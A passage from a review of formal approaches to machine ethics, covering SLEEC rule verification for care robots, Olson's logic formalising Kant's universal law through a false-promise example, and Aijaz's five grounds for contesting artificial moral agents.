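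Once the rules are consistent, developers can check a model of the robot's design against them. In Calinescu and colleagues' example, the design lets the robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The checker returns a counterexample in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients for a meal. The robot abandons the ingredients after three minutes and calls for help after five, one minute too late. The engineers can then correct the design before a real user falls.

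Calinescu and colleagues want the developers to cancel the project if they can't find a stable set of rules or build a robot that follows them. But they admit that nobody yet has a good test of whether a set of rules is sufficient, or an agreed method for settling conflicts between values.

### A logic for Kant's universal law

SLEEC depends on people to supply the moral content. In *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, Olson (2026) instead tries to derive norms from a procedure. Under Kant's formula of universal law, people should act only on a maxim that they can at the same time will as a universal law. A maxim is a principle of the form "I will do this action for this purpose". Olson uses a practical reading of the formula, under which a maxim is wrong if the action would no longer achieve its purpose in a world where everyone acted on the maxim.

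The logic has four main parts:

- Does(a, b): agent a performs action b.
- Causes(Does(a, b), p): performing it brings about the result p.
- Wills(a, p): the agent is committed to making p true.
- For(Does(a, b), p): the agent's maxim is to do b in order to achieve p.

Another operation turns a maxim into a universal law by replacing particular people with variables. In Olson's main example, Karli wants money to travel and considers falsely promising Jan that she will repay a loan. The universal law is that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone. Karli's maxim is permissible only if she can will both it and this law without contradiction.

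The proof depends on three facts about the world: somebody else also wants travel money, a promise to repay gets someone money only if the lender believes it, and people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

Suppose Karli wills the universal law. The other person who wants travel money then makes a false promise, so nobody believes promises, and they no longer get anyone money. Karli has therefore willed a world in which her own false promise fails, but by acting on her maxim, she also wills that it succeeds. In this logic, an agent cannot will both something and its opposite, so her maxim is impermissible.

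The main attraction of this approach is that its assumptions include no rule against lying. The logic also takes account of purposes. Olson argues that it would condemn killing a rival job candidate by cutting them with a knife, but permit a surgeon to cut a willing patient to save their life, without a special exception for surgery.

But the proof does not establish the three facts, and the third is false if taken literally. People sometimes make false promises, yet lenders still believe other borrowers. Under Olson's version, a single false promise would make even honest promises useless for getting money. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional abuse and that the logic would need words such as "few" and "most" to express this. The logic also lacks a full account of causation.

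The logic does not find the maxim either, so someone has to supply it, and the verdict can depend on the wording. Olson notes that if Karli described murdering Jan as destroying a collection of cells, the logic might permit the murder. Choosing a fair description probably requires some of the moral judgement that the procedure was supposed to replace. The logic treats any maxim it can't prove permissible as impermissible, but this default doesn't help when a misleading description passes the test.

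Even a complete formal version of Kant's principle would not show that Kant was right. A utilitarian could accept every step of the proof and still think Karli should make the false promise if it did enough good.

### Who may dispute the rules?

People who live with an agent may disagree with its rules even if the agent follows them perfectly. *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (Aijaz, 2026) proposes five grounds on which an outside party could challenge such an agent. The table applies them to an invented case in which a care robot calls an ambulance for a woman who has fallen and refused help.

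| Ground | Possible objection |
|---|---|
| Ethical | The robot should have respected her refusal |
| Epistemological (about what the agent knew) | It misheard her answer |
| Explainable | Nobody can find out why it made the call |
| Empirical | It understood the situation, but its response did not work as intended |
| Evaluative | She had no way to stop it or correct it afterwards |

A proof that the robot follows its rules would not fully answer any of these objections. It would show that the call was not caused by a programming error in the part that applies the rules, so the woman could complain about the rule or the microphone instead.

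Aijaz also considers whether the harm reaches the individual, those close to them, society or the whole world. An agent that helps one person at home affects fewer people than one that decides who gets a bank loan. But Aijaz expects a problem to be easier to contest once it affects a community and not just one person, so the woman with the ambulance might wait longer for a remedy than a group of rejected borrowers.

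Aijaz considers the ability to intervene and override the most important ground and holds that human decisions must take precedence over the agent's. This principle does not settle which human should decide. The woman may want the robot to leave her alone, while her daughter wants it to call for help every time. The framework allows a challenge based on any valid ethical theory, so one could appeal to autonomy and the other to consequences. Aijaz accepts that some cases have no clear answer and that the legal routes for a challenge are still uncertain.

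Another weakness, as Aijaz notes, is that outsiders usually contest an agent only after its release, when it may already have made a great many decisions, and that in medicine or war there may be no time to object. SLEEC lets people dispute a rule before the robot enters anyone's home, but only if the developers invite them to the discussion.
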